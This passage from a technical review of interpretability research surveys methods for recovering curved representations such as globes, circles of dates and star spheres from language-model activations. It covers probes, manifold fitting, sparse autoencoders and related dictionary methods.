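The evidence suggests that Llama-2-7B has a fairly good coarse map, with some real but rough order within countries. Most of its probe score seems to come from which country a place is in. Llama-2-7B was the largest model Barenholtz tested, and it dates from 2023, so larger or newer models could well do better.

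The table lists the minimum checks for a study that reads coordinates with a linear probe. They all test what the activations contain, and finding out whether the model uses that information requires an intervention.

| Check | What it can rule out | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle coordinates among places | A fluke | The true coordinates score no better than the shuffled ones |
| Move whole countries to random positions | A score that needs only country membership | The scrambled world scores nearly as well as the real one |
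| Randomise the weights, and predict from spelling | Location information already in the input | Either baseline comes close to the trained network |
| Withhold whole countries | Positions supplied by the training labels | Withheld places land near the middle of the training data |
| Probe static word embeddings | Structure that needs no processing in context | The fixed vectors score as well as the network |
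| Correlate within countries | Sorting by country alone | The correlation is close to zero |

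## Recovering a curved shape when the variable is labelled

A researcher who suspects that a network lays places out on a globe can use the same regression and change the labels from latitude and longitude to three coordinates in space. This works for any shape the researcher can write down in advance. When the shape is unknown, other methods estimate it from the activations and labels together.

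### A globe in Llama-3

The post *there is a globe in your llm*, from October 2024, describes such a probe for Gurnee and Tegmark's world places. Its author converted each latitude and longitude into X, Y and Z coordinates, fed the bare place names to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and recorded the activation at the last token, 70% of the way through the layers. On a held-out fifth of the places, the average error was 535 miles, measured in a straight line through the Earth.

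An error of 535 miles rules out a bare flat map, meaning activations that hold latitude and longitude as two straight axes and nothing else. For places spread evenly over the Earth, latitude predicts Z with an R² of 0.99 and longitude predicts Y with an R² of 0.56. Neither helps with X, the axis that points to where the Greenwich meridian crosses the equator, because X falls off equally to the east and west of that point, and to the north and south. Over the three coordinates together, R² can't exceed 0.52. Few real places are in the Pacific, which makes the task easier, but a rough calculation still gives a typical error of around 2,000 miles for a flat map.

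But activations always hold more than a map. If they also record which country a place is in, the regression can use the country directions to supply whatever the flat map lacks. Barenholtz's country averages show how well country membership alone can predict location. This is more of a concern with the post's data, because its author dropped about 7,000 of the 40,000 places after the model failed to name their country, leaving those for which country membership is most reliable.

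The probe shows that X, Y and Z are readable, but we would also expect this if the model had a flat map with country labels attached. Withholding whole countries when fitting the probe would better distinguish this from a globe, because if the model represents a true globe, a probe fitted without the Americas should still put them in the right place.

### The night sky

Berdnikov and Liokumovich used much less data for their probe. Their 2026 study covered 188 objects: 85 bright stars, the 88 official constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and star clusters. Each object's position is a point on an imaginary sphere around the Earth, ignoring its distance. For a constellation, which covers an area, they used the centre. They used 25 prompts per object, such as "on star charts X sits beside", which gave them 4,700 activations per layer.

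The probes predicted the three coordinates from only the top four or eight principal components. In six of the seven models, they had R² values of 0.65 to 0.85 and median errors of 12° to 21°. Random guesses would have a median error of 90°. A typical constellation has a radius of 10° to 15°, so the better probes usually put an object in roughly the right constellation or one next to it.

These scores are above 0.52, the limit for a flat chart of evenly spread objects, and eight components leave little room for a separate record of 88 constellations that could explain the excess. Berdnikov and Liokumovich also tested the flat chart directly. They measured the distances between objects in the eight-component space and estimated how much each candidate axis contributed to them, using three axes from the sphere and two from the chart. The sphere's polar axis is almost the same as the chart's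 latitude axis, so the analysis can't separate their contributions. When they left out that pair, the sphere's other axes still contributed strongly. The contribution of the chart's longitude axis, which jumps from 360° back to 0°, was zero or slightly negative.

This is good evidence against that chart in those components, but other flat charts would need separate tests. For example, a chart centred on the north celestial pole has no such jump, although it would spread the far southern constellations around its rim.

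The researchers also considered whether the models might place the stars in real three-dimensional space. Distances to the stars in the dataset vary by a factor of about a thousand, but an object's distance from the centre of the fitted sphere was not consistently related to its true distance. It depended more on the type of object, and constellations lay further out than stars.

A network that only grouped objects by constellation would do fairly well on their leave-one-out test, because when Betelgeuse is left out, the probe still trains on Orion, Rigel and the Orion Nebula. Withholding a whole region of the sky would be a stricter test, for the same reason that withholding a country is.

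The result also depends heavily on the prompts. Berdnikov and Liokumovich began with a more varied set and kept the kinds that gave better scores. These prompts asked about an object's immediate surroundings and made clear that the subject was the night sky. With generic prompts, even the top 32 components held only a weak signal, which faded through the layers. The scores therefore describe what these models compute when asked for a neighbour, and probably overstate how prominent the sphere is with other prompts.

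This may be because the model is about to name a neighbour, so two objects with similar lists of neighbours should produce similar activations. Enough overlapping lists could arrange the objects on a sphere even if the model never retrieves a coordinate. Karkada and colleagues give a similar explanation of how circles form from word statistics, and Berdnikov and Liokumovich leave open how well it explains the model's representation of the sky.

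The seventh model, gpt-oss-120b, can state accurate positions after reasoning, even though its sphere is hard to decode. The experiment recorded activations without any reasoning, so gpt-oss may compute positions only when it reasons. Even in the other models, the sphere is much coarser than the coordinates they can state. Berdnikov and Liokumovich say they don't know what role the sphere plays.

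### Comparing several shapes

A good fit to one shape is weak evidence for that shape if others fit equally well. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to test many shapes on the same activations.

The researcher describes each candidate shape by a distance between labels. For dates on a circle, let δ be the gap between two dates as a fraction of the year, going the shorter way round. The distance is 2 sin(πδ), the length of the straight line between the two points on a circle of radius one. Dates half a year apart are 2 units apart, and dates three months apart are about 1.41 units apart. For a straight timeline, the distance is the difference between the dates.

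Classical multidimensional scaling converts the table of distances into coordinates. It squares the distances, subtracts the row and column averages, multiplies by −½, and takes the leading eigenvectors of the result, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. For the circular distances, this returns a circle. A ridge probe W then predicts these coordinates from the activations. If the researcher already knows the coordinates, as with a globe, multidimensional scaling is unnecessary and the method reduces to the probe in the LessWrong post.

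The score, called stress, compares distances between held-out predictions with the distances dᵢⱼ that the shape requires:

S = Σ(‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ²

A stress of 0 means a perfect fit. Tiblias and colleagues tried seven shapes on prompts about three people, each with a date, a time or a duration attached. Dates fitted a circle best, and durations fitted a line on which equal ratios are equal distances, so a day is about as far from a week as a month is from seven months. However, the durations in the dataset were spaced in roughly that way, and the researchers warn that this could have produced the result.

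As in the night-sky study, the best-fitting shape depended on the task as well as the concept. When the prompt ended with a question about who did something first, the activation at its last token followed a circle of dates, but when the question was who did it in a given season, the same dates formed separate clusters.

For cities, they used prompts that gave three people's home towns and asked which of two lived closer to the third. A sphere had the lowest stress in all three models, ahead of a flat map, a cylinder, and a layout based on distances along the Earth's surface. The margins were small. In Llama-3.2-3B, stress was 0.10 for the sphere and 0.12 to 0.15 for the alternatives. The models answered only 49% to 55% of the questions correctly, about the same as guessing.

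Scores this close are typical of the method. For most of the time-related tasks, even ten-fold cross-validation repeated five times couldn't separate the best shape from the next few, so Tiblias and colleagues resampled the data 500 times to get a stable ranking. This shows that the best shape didn't come first just because of which prompts were in the test set, but an untested shape could still fit better. When the question had only two possible answers, such as a warm or a cold month, nearly every shape got an identical score, since two points can be placed a given distance apart on any shape.

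A deeper limitation is that the method fits a new projection W for each shape, so it tests whether the activations contain a shape's coordinates, which is a weaker claim than that they have that shape. For example, if the activations lie on the parabola (z, z²), projecting them onto the first axis gives a perfect straight line, and keeping both axes gives a perfect parabola. Both hypotheses would have zero stress, although only the parabola describes the layout.

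### Learning the shape from the data

An ordinary probe fixes a target, such as latitude, and looks for weights that predict it. Modell's Manifold Probe, published in 2026, also searches over targets to find the functions of latitude and longitude that are easiest to read, so it does not need a list of candidate functions.

It starts from the additive model, x = φ(z) + η, in which η is everything in the activation apart from the concept z. Any manifold φ(z) has the form

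φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + … + u_d f_d(z)

where the f's are ordinary functions of z, such as a cosine, and each u is the direction in which the network stores one of them. The probe has to find both.

To find the first function, it chooses f, the weights w and the constant b together, so as to minimise

Σ(f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ₁‖w‖² + λ₂∫f″(z)² dz

The first term is the error of the linear readout and the second is the usual ridge penalty. The third penalises functions that bend sharply. Without it, f could fit noise in the training data.

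The search also needs constraints, because setting f and w to zero would give zero error. The function f must therefore have an average of zero and an average square of one over the training data. Each later function must also be uncorrelated with the ones already found, or the probe would return the same function repeatedly.

This looks like a hard problem because f could be any smooth function, but it has an exact solution. Modell builds f from a fixed set of short, smooth bumps called splines, so that f is a weighted sum of known functions with unknown weights β. Let H be the table of spline values with one row per example, and A the matrix of activations, both with their column averages subtracted. For any given β, the best w is the ridge solution for the target Hβ:

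w = (AᵀA + λ₁I)⁻¹AᵀHβ

Substituting this back removes w and leaves a quadratic expression βᵀMβ, with

M = Hᵀ(I − P)H + λ₂S,  P = A(AᵀA + λ₁I)⁻¹Aᵀ

Here P is the matrix that turns a target into its ridge prediction, so I − P leaves the part of the target that the activations can't predict. S is the matrix that makes βᵀSβ equal to the bending penalty. Minimising βᵀMβ with the average square of f held at one is a generalised eigenvalue problem:

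Mβ = νGβ,  G = HᵀH/n

where n is the number of examples. The eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue ν gives the most readable function, the next smallest gives the second, and so on. Without the penalties, ν/n is exactly 1 − R² for that function on the training data.

What remains is to find the storage directions. For each function, the probe averages the centred activations, weighting each by the value of the function:

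u_k = (1/n) Σ f_k(zᵢ)(xᵢ − x̄)

η averages out if it is unrelated to z, and the other functions average out because they are uncorrelated with f_k, which leaves only u_k. As in Garg and colleagues' analysis, u_k generally differs from the readout w_k, which must also avoid interference.

In practice, Modell finds the functions by alternating between two ridge regressions, one that improves w for the current f and one that improves f for the current w. This converges to the same solution and makes it easy to choose both penalties from the data at each step.

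### A noisy circle

Suppose the activation stores an angle z as the point (3 cos z, 3 sin z) on a circle of radius 3, with independent noise of variance ½ added to each coordinate. The angles are spread evenly from 0° to 360°, and there is enough data to ignore the penalties.

An ordinary probe for the angle gets an R² of only 0.55, because it reaches 0.61 on a perfect circle and the noise removes a tenth of that. The Manifold Probe instead compares all functions of z. One such function is f(z) = √2 cos z, where the √2 makes its average square one. The first coordinate of the activation has a variance of 4.5 from the circle and 0.5 from the noise, so the R² for this function is 4.5/5 = 0.9. The R² for √2 sin z is the same. Faster waves such as cos 2z are uncorrelated with both coordinates, so their R² is zero. The values of ν/n are therefore 0.1, 0.1, 1, 1 and so on, and the jump after the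 second value shows that the manifold spans two dimensions.

Averaging the activations with the weights √2 cos z gives a storage vector of length 3/√2 along the first axis. Multiplying this vector by √2 cos z gives 3 cos z along that axis, and the same steps with the sine give 3 sin z along the second, so the fitted manifold is a circle with the correct radius of 3. The linear readouts give a circle of radius 2.7 on average, because regression pulls noisy predictions towards the mean. This is why Modell estimates the storage directions separately.

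The fitted functions have equal values at 0° and 360°, so the curve closes without anyone specifying that these are the same angle. A much larger source of unrelated variation would not disturb the result, provided it lay in other directions. If the same activation also encoded the language of the text with a variance of 100, principal component analysis would find language before the circle, but the Manifold Probe would still find the circle first.

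Searching over functions and weights together makes it easy to overfit real data, so R² has to be measured on held-out examples. The method also needs far more examples than the activation has entries. Modell estimates that the largest current models might require tens of thousands of examples, and suggests first reducing the activations to their principal components when fewer are available.

### Years and places in Llama-2-7b

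Modell ran the probe on layer-16 activations of Llama-2-7b for the American places and for 29,503 songs, films and books. For the dates, the most readable function was almost exactly the date itself. An ordinary date probe scored nearly the same as this function at every layer, so Gurnee and Tegmark had chosen the best single target, but they could not have known about the further functions, which bend the timeline into a curve.

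For places, the Manifold Probe found a function of location that was more readable than either latitude or longitude. Three functions stood out from the rest at every layer, whereas a flat sheet has only two independent ones. The Earth's curvature could hardly explain the third, because it accounts for very little of the distance between places within the mainland United States.

For both datasets, the functions became more readable through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, as Gurnee and Tegmark found for ordinary probes. Modell also used the fitted time curve to change the release years the model gave.

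### When the rest of the activation isn't independent

The averaging step works only if η is unrelated to z. Otherwise, the average activation at each value of z is φ(z) plus the average of η at that value.

Suppose a network stores dates along a straight line and has a separate direction for films. If films make up 20% of the works from 1950, 60% of those from 1985 and 20% of those from 2020, the average activation moves out along the film direction and back again. The probe would therefore recover an arch. More data wouldn't remove it, because the arch is a real property of the averages. Testing on a random held-out sample wouldn't expose the problem either, because film titles do help to predict date in such a dataset.

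Llama-2's inputs depart from independence in similar ways. The spelling of a place name gives clues to its location. The strings for works include the creator's name, as in "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody", and most creators worked in only a few decades. Some of the functions that pick out a decade or a state could therefore come from names rather than from a map or timeline. Researchers can check whether the shape stays the same when they fit the probe to films alone, or to places with similar kinds of names. They could also balance the dataset so that the mix of types is constant over time.

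The additive model can fail too. *The Shape of Beliefs* examined how Llama-3.2-1B represents the mean and spread of a stream of random numbers. Varying the mean at a fixed spread traced one curve in the activations, and varying the spread at a fixed mean traced another. If the model stored the two quantities in superposition, adding the curves would give the layout for every combination of mean and spread, but the sum did not match the observed layout. A Manifold Probe for the mean would then average over the spreads in the data, so a different mix of spreads could give a different curve. Fitting a joint label of mean and spread would avoid this but would require many more examples.

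### A probe for every value

Yocum and colleagues introduced linear field probes, which replace the search for functions with a family of ordinary probes. They designed these probes for activations that store a function rather than a single value. For instance, a network tracking a hidden object might store how likely the object is to be at each point in a room. A linear field probe assigns a direction Ψ(z) to every point z, and the dot product of the activation x with Ψ(z) gives the stored function's value at z. As z moves around the room, Ψ(z) traces out a shape in activation space.

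When each activation has one known value, researchers usually divide the range into bins and train a classifier with one direction per bin. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, the model read a long list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution whose mean was one of nine values, spaced 50 apart. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions matched the distribution well. A classifier with one direction per mean identified the correct mean with an accuracy of 0.87 at the first layer and 0.99 at the last.

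High accuracy would be possible even if the nine means were unrelated, since a classifier for cats, dogs and horses also gives each class its own direction. The evidence for a continuous shape came from comparing the directions. Those for nearby means were similar, and the similarity fell smoothly with distance. The direction for 350 could also be estimated from the directions for other means, without training on 350. The Manifold Probe can't provide this kind of evidence as directly, because it assumes smoothness.

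The study also trained a classifier to separate 300 from 350 and applied it to other neighbouring pairs. Accuracy fell for pairs further from 300 and 350, which the study took as evidence of curvature. If the values lay on a straight line, the same direction would separate every pair, but each pair would need its own threshold. The fall in accuracy is therefore evidence of curvature only if the threshold is adjusted for each pair.

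To draw the shape, we put the cosine similarities between every pair of directions into a table and use its leading eigenvectors as coordinates. The picture shows the geometry of the probe directions, which can differ from that of the activations. For example, if the activations form a circle but the noise variance is nine times as large along one axis as along the other, the best classifier relies mostly on the quieter axis, and its directions form an ellipse nine times as long as it is wide. Someone looking only at the probes would correctly see a closed loop but get its proportions badly wrong.

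Modell notes that another group proposed fitting classifiers this way in a study of how a language model counts the characters in a line of text. The bins need to be narrow enough to show fine structure but wide enough to leave sufficient examples for each direction. Binning a two-dimensional map at the resolution of Modell's splines, 40 by 80, would take thousands of classes, many containing only a few places.

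### Distances along the manifold

All of these methods look for linear readouts. Modell and colleagues instead tried to recover distances between values of a concept, such as the number of days between two dates, by measuring along the manifold.

Straight-line distance through activation space can be misleading. Suppose a network stores an angle as

φ(z) = (cos z, sin z, cos 2z, sin 2z)/√2

This is a closed loop that winds through four dimensions. Two points 120° apart on it are 1.73 units apart in a straight line, while two points 180° apart are 1.41 units apart, so straight-line distance ranks the opposite points as closer. Measuring distance along the loop gives the correct order, because each degree covers the same length of curve.

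Modell and colleagues prove that this works in general under two conditions. The first is that the map from the concept to the activations is continuous and one-to-one. They also assume that the activations have length one and that the concept is a closed and bounded set, such as a circle or a finite stretch of time. The manifold then has the same topology as the concept, so a stretch of time gives a curve with two ends and a cycle gives a loop.

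The second condition is that the cosine similarity between nearby points must depend only on the distance d between them in the concept, through a smooth function g(d²) that decreases at zero. The same g must apply everywhere. The condition doesn't restrict similarity between distant points, so the twisted loop qualifies.

The theorem then states that for any path through the concept,

length on the manifold = √(−2g′(0)) × length in the concept

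so the shortest path between two points on the manifold corresponds to the shortest path in the concept. The proof starts from the fact that, for vectors of length one, half the squared straight-line distance equals one minus the cosine similarity. For nearby points this is g(0) − g(d²), or approximately −g′(0)d². Each short step on the manifold is therefore √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the matching step in the concept. Splitting a path into ever shorter steps makes the error vanish, and adding the steps gives the result. On the twisted loop, the cosine similarity is ½(cos d + cos 2d), which is about 1 − 1.25d² for small d, so the factor is √2.5, or about 1.58.

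To apply this, Modell and colleagues connect each activation to its K nearest neighbours, using the smallest K that keeps the whole graph connected. They then measure the length of the shortest path between two points. For the 365 dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, path length had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between dates. For colours, the match with distance around the colour wheel was weaker.

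The years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 meet the first condition but not the second. Their order along the curve was almost perfect (Spearman rank correlation above 0.99), but recent years took up more of the curve than early ones. The researchers replaced each year with the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2. Path lengths then matched the new distances with a correlation of 0.99. On this scale, the gap between 1998 and 1999 is almost six times as large as the gap between 1900 and 1901.

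It is hard to know how much weight to give such a fit, because any curve of finite length will match the distances in its concept perfectly if we can relabel the concept by position along the curve. The logarithm is persuasive only because it is a simple formula with an understandable reference date. It would be more persuasive if it also passed a test on another model with a different release date.

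Neighbour graphs are also sensitive to noise. If noise creates one false link between a January date and a July date, the distance between them drops from half the loop to a single step, and the routes between many other dates get shorter too. Modell and colleagues say that researchers often have to remove such links by hand. Unrelated content in the activations also distorts distances, because two activations for the same date can be far apart if the texts differ in other ways. The graph doesn't average out these differences, so Modell and colleagues had to isolate the concept beforehand, using the first few principal components for dates and colours and a sparse autoencoder for years.

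### What labels each method needs

| Method | Label for each activation | What else the researcher supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Regression onto a chosen shape | A position on the shape | The shape's coordinates |
| Supervised multidimensional scaling | A value | A distance between values for each candidate shape |
| Manifold Probe | A value on a known range or map | A family of smooth functions |
| Linear field probe with bins | A bin | The division into bins |
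| Neighbour graph | None to build it, a value to interpret it | Activations that mostly isolate the concept |

A binned field probe can work with the least detailed labels. It would work on photographs labelled only by country, and the similarities between the country directions could then suggest which countries are close together in the network's representation. The Manifold Probe needs exact values, but it can use examples at every position without needing many at any one. The neighbour graph can reveal a loop before anyone has identified what it represents, but dates are still needed to measure whether the loop matches the calendar.

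A flexible method can't make up for labelling the wrong variable. A Manifold Probe given only the disc colours in Othello-GPT would find almost nothing along the "mine" and "yours" directions, however many functions it tried. Labelling each activation with both the colour and the player about to move would fix this, because their product would then be a function the probe could find.

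## Finding curved structure without labels

A researcher who has date labels can average all the activations for the same date, which cancels out whatever is unrelated to the date. Without labels, the researcher doesn't know which activations share a date, or even that dates are worth looking for. Each activation also adds many concepts together. Suppose a network stores the month on one circle and the hour on another. Their sum is a doughnut-shaped surface in four dimensions, and neither circle is visible unless the researcher happens to plot the right plane. The leading principal components may not help, since they can mix a dozen unrelated concepts.

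Most methods for this task assume sparsity, meaning that each input contains only a few of the concepts a network can represent. If months and hours usually appear in different texts, most activations contain at most one of the two circles, and an algorithm may be able to separate them.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a dictionary d₁, …, dₘ. Each direction has length one, and the dictionary usually has many more directions than the activation has entries. For example, GPT-2 Small's activations have 768 entries, and Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) trained dictionaries of 24,576 directions on them in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*.

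Given an activation x, the autoencoder computes a coefficient for each direction,

aⱼ = max(0, eⱼ·x + cⱼ)

and adds up the directions to get x̂ = a₁d₁ + … + aₘdₘ. Training adjusts the e's, c's and d's to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ)

over a large set of activations. The first term is the error, and the second pushes most of the coefficients to zero. Many newer versions drop the second term and keep only the k largest coefficients. Nobody supplies labels at any point. Afterwards, researchers work out what a direction stands for by looking at the inputs that give it a large coefficient.

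### Why a dictionary cuts a circle into pieces

This design suits concepts that occupy one direction each. On a circle it has an awkward side effect.

Four directions (north, south, east and west) are enough to rebuild every point on a circle of radius 1 exactly. A point at 45° needs two coefficients of 0.71, which add 1.41λ to the loss. If the dictionary also had a direction at 45°, the same point would add only λ. With N evenly spaced directions, the average sum of coefficients for an exact rebuild is tan(π/N)/(π/N), which is 1.27 for four directions, 1.05 for eight and 1.006 for 24. Each extra direction brings the average closer to its lower limit of 1.

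Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on this circle with 4, 8 and 24 directions, and each direction covered its own arc. The loss could keep falling until dozens of directions covered the circle. Dalili and Mahdavi prove more generally that, for spheres of any dimension, adding another direction from the same subspace lowers the loss even when the dictionary can already rebuild the sphere perfectly.

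A strict limit on the number of active directions can also split the circle among many directions. If only one direction may be active at a time, keeping the error within 10% of the radius takes 32 directions, and keeping it within 1% takes 315. On an ordinary sphere, making the error ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many directions. The limit no longer forces this split once it allows as many active directions as the number of dimensions the shape spans. Dalili and Mahdavi say that their proof about the penalty doesn't carry over to autoencoders that keep the k largest coefficients.

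A researcher who inspects one direction at a time may find "late spring" and "early summer" and never notice a circle of months. These fragments also use up directions in the dictionary. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, one very common manifold absorbed so many that a dictionary of 100 million directions covered only 3 million features. They don't know whether this happens in real dictionaries. When they let the points vary in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the autoencoders stopped covering the circle with small pieces, and real representations may well vary in that way.

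### Putting the pieces back together

Engels and colleagues used the fragmentation to search for curved structure. If a dictionary covers a circle with many directions, neighbouring directions should point nearly the same way. With 24 directions, neighbours are 15° apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.97. They connected every pair of directions whose similarity exceeded a threshold and treated each connected group as a cluster. Opposite sides of the circle end up in the same cluster because a chain of neighbours links them. They also used spectral clustering, a standard method for dividing a graph into groups.

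For each cluster, they rebuilt the activations using only that cluster's directions, which removes most of the other concepts. They then examined the principal components of the result. They did this for every layer of GPT-2 and three layers of Mistral 7B, an open language model from 2023.

Some clusters are just several simple features lumped together, so they needed a definition of a feature that is multi-dimensional in its own right. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts, a and b, that meet either of two conditions:

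- The parts are statistically independent, so knowing a tells you nothing about b. The feature is then separable.
- The feature is a mixture of two kinds of case that don't overlap, and in one of them b stays constant. Their example is the breed of a dog, with a separate direction for each breed.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into independent parts or into parts that are never active together. A circle is irreducible. However you rotate the axes, knowing a point's horizontal position leaves at most two possible vertical positions, so the two coordinates are never independent.

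Real data never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how close each cluster came. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations, and it is zero if some rotation makes the parts independent. The mixture index is the largest fraction of points that fit inside a narrow band, whose half-width is a tenth of the points' typical distance from its centre line. At most about 22% of the points on an evenly covered circle fit in such a band, compared with at least half for two directions that are equally common and never active together. A promising cluster has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

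The search found rings of weekdays and months in the right order in both models, and a ring of twentieth-century years in GPT-2. Among 1,000 clusters in GPT-2, these three ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a score that combined the two indices, but a different way of combining them put one of the three at 105th. The researchers had already picked out the rings by eye, so the ranking shows that the tests match human judgement, not that they would have found the rings on their own. The method did recover known shapes from artificial data. In the language models, the only reference was the calendar, which sets the order of the months but not how a network should arrange them. The calendar gives no reason for years to form a ring, and the theory of Karkada and colleagues predicts an open arch, which can look much like a ring in a plot.

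The rings are closer to cones. The first principal component of each cluster was usually a measure of intensity, which sets the radius, and the ring appeared in the second and third components. Variation in radius stopped the fragmentation in Michaud and colleagues' toy experiment, but the dictionaries here still split the rings into enough pieces to form clusters.

Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable examples. They couldn't tell whether the clustering was too weak, whether most such features have more than two dimensions, or whether few exist.

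### Is a map one feature or two?

Engels and colleagues give the latitude and longitude of a place as an example of a separable feature. If the two are independent, a flat map counts as two one-dimensional features that describe the same places, so a search for irreducible features should skip it.

Whether latitude and longitude are independent depends on the places as well as the network. They are independent for towns spread evenly over a rectangular state like Colorado. They are dependent for towns spread evenly over a round island, because a town at the northern tip has to be near the middle from east to west. The same flat layout in the same network would therefore be reducible for the first set of towns and irreducible for the second.

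A globe is irreducible if the places cover it evenly, because X² + Y² + Z² = 1 makes the coordinates depend on each other. A timeline bent into a parabola is also irreducible, because the second coordinate is the square of the first. The American map that Modell found in Llama-2-7b bends through more than two dimensions, so it would probably count as irreducible too. The definition therefore favours curved maps, and failing to find a map this way is not evidence that there is no flat one. A dictionary could represent a flat map as a few separate directions for north, south, east and west, which linear probes with labels would find easily.

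### Calendar arithmetic

Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the rings by giving them prompts like "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". The table shows how many answers each model got right.

| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would get about 7 weekday questions and 12 month questions right. GPT-2 has the rings but can't do the task, so finding a ring in a model is little evidence of what the model can do with it. Llama and Mistral failed at the same sums when they were written as plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

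For Llama and Mistral, the researchers fitted a linear probe from the top five principal components to the cosine and sine of the starting day. To change Monday to Thursday, for example, they moved the activation to Thursday's point on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt that said "Thursday". It usually worked better than swapping all five components. When they tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

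That probe needed labels, so the researchers also tried the plane that the sparse autoencoder had found at layer 8 of Mistral, using labels only to place the weekdays around it. They measured success by the model's score for the old answer minus its score for the new one, so a negative number means the new answer now scores higher. The average was −2.01 with the autoencoder's plane and −2.58 with the labelled probe, or odds of about 7 to 1 and 13 to 1 for the new answer. When they applied both to layer 6 without refitting, the autoencoder's plane still gave −2.32, but the labelled probe stopped working, with an average of 0.03. The plane found without labels may therefore be closer to the one the model uses, although this is a single comparison on one task.

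Averaging away the rest of the activation makes the result easier to interpret. The result shows that the circle is enough to carry the starting day through the calculation, but the unedited model may also use a backup copy of the day, which the averaging would have removed.

### How dictionaries represent known curves

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* examines this fragmentation and distinguishes three outcomes. In capture, a small fixed set of directions spans the shape, and the same set is active at every point. In shattering, different directions cover different parts of the shape with hardly any overlap. In dilution, many redundant directions overlap, and no small set spans the whole shape.

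Capture is possible in principle. The study proves that an ideal sparse decoder will use only the k directions that span the shape if the dictionary contains them, the reconstruction error is low, and every pair of directions in the dictionary has a cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1). This limit is 1/3 for a circle and 1/5 for a sphere. But the theorem takes the dictionary as given, and Dalili and Mahdavi's result suggests that training with the usual penalty will tend to spoil such a dictionary by adding more directions.

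The study's first experiment used artificial activations, so the true shapes were known. It placed 48 shapes, including circles, spheres, coils and Möbius strips, in a space of 128 dimensions, added a few together for each activation, and trained dictionaries of 512 directions. Capture was best when about four directions could be active at once. Allowing fewer forced unrelated shapes to share directions, while allowing more led to dilution.

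The second experiment used layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and five types of sparse autoencoder, trained on 500 million tokens. The reference shapes came from labelled prompts that varied one concept at a time, such as age, temperature, colour or the day of the week. For each shape, the researchers picked autoencoder directions one at a time, choosing those that explained the most variance. The explained variance kept rising well past the number of dimensions the shape spans, so the researchers concluded that the shape was diluted across more directions than it needed. For the concept of calendar years, many autoencoders had some directions that became active for years ending in a particular digit and others that tracked the decade.

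The study then asked how to regroup the pieces. Cosine similarity, which Engels and colleagues had used, did badly. It depends on having enough pieces for neighbours to be close. If four directions cover a circle, their similarities are 0 or −1, and the clustering leaves them apart. The study instead looked at which directions are active together. It set sᵢ to +1 if direction i is active and −1 if not, and fitted an Ising model, borrowed from the physics of magnets:

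p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The h terms account for how often each direction is active in general. A positive J means that two directions tend to be active together, given the activity of the others, and a negative J means that they tend not to be. Negative links are informative too, because directions that cover different parts of one shape rarely appear together.

In a small test on nine directions, three each for colours, weekdays and temperature, the Ising links clearly separated the three concepts. A simpler measure, the probability that one direction is active given that another is, also separated them clearly. Without labels, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a new group for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements, but there was no known shape to compare it with. The study describes this kind of regrouping as a workaround.

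### Quadratic features

Another approach is to give the autoencoder building blocks that can bend. In Dooms and Gauderis (2025), *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, each feature multiplies two linear functions of the activation:

fⱼ(x) = (lⱼ·x)(rⱼ·x)

If l and r both point along the first axis, the feature is x₁². Adding a second feature, x₂², gives x₁² + x₂², which is constant on any circle centred on the origin. A weighted sum of such features can therefore describe a circle, a cone or an ellipsoid with a quadratic equation. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct the products xᵢxⱼ of all pairs of entries instead of the entries. The 1,024 entries of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, give about a million products, but algebraic simplification makes it possible to train without computing each one.

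This design lets researchers find a candidate shape from the trained weights alone. Dooms and Gauderis forced the features through a bottleneck, so that features that vary together had to share space. They then took groups of ten closely linked features. Each group's combined quadratic formula picks out the three dimensions of activation space that matter most to it. They projected real activations into that space only after finding it, to see what shape the activations formed.

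They inspected about 50 candidates. Most of the concepts looked mainly linear, with one or a few spikes sticking out of a large cloud, but roughly half also showed some nonlinear structure. The published pictures include an off-centre circle for the first digits of years and a triangle for different senses of "new".

They judged all of this by eye and chose the most interesting cases to publish. Nobody knows the true shapes, and they made no comparison with a baseline such as a network with random weights, so "roughly half" is better read as a first impression than as a measured rate. Autoencoders trained from different random starts were over 99% similar in how they rebuilt the products. This shows that the training is stable, but it can still consistently give the wrong shape. They left causal tests to future work.

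### Dictionaries of blocks

A more direct fix is to build the dictionary from small blocks of directions instead of single directions. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, call this a block-sparse featurizer. Each block spans a subspace of, say, three dimensions. The encoder computes three coefficients for every block, keeps the k blocks whose coefficient vectors are longest, and sets the rest to zero. An active block counts once toward k, whatever values its three coefficients take. A block that spans north and east already reaches every point on the circle, so adding a direction at 45° no longer makes the code sparser.

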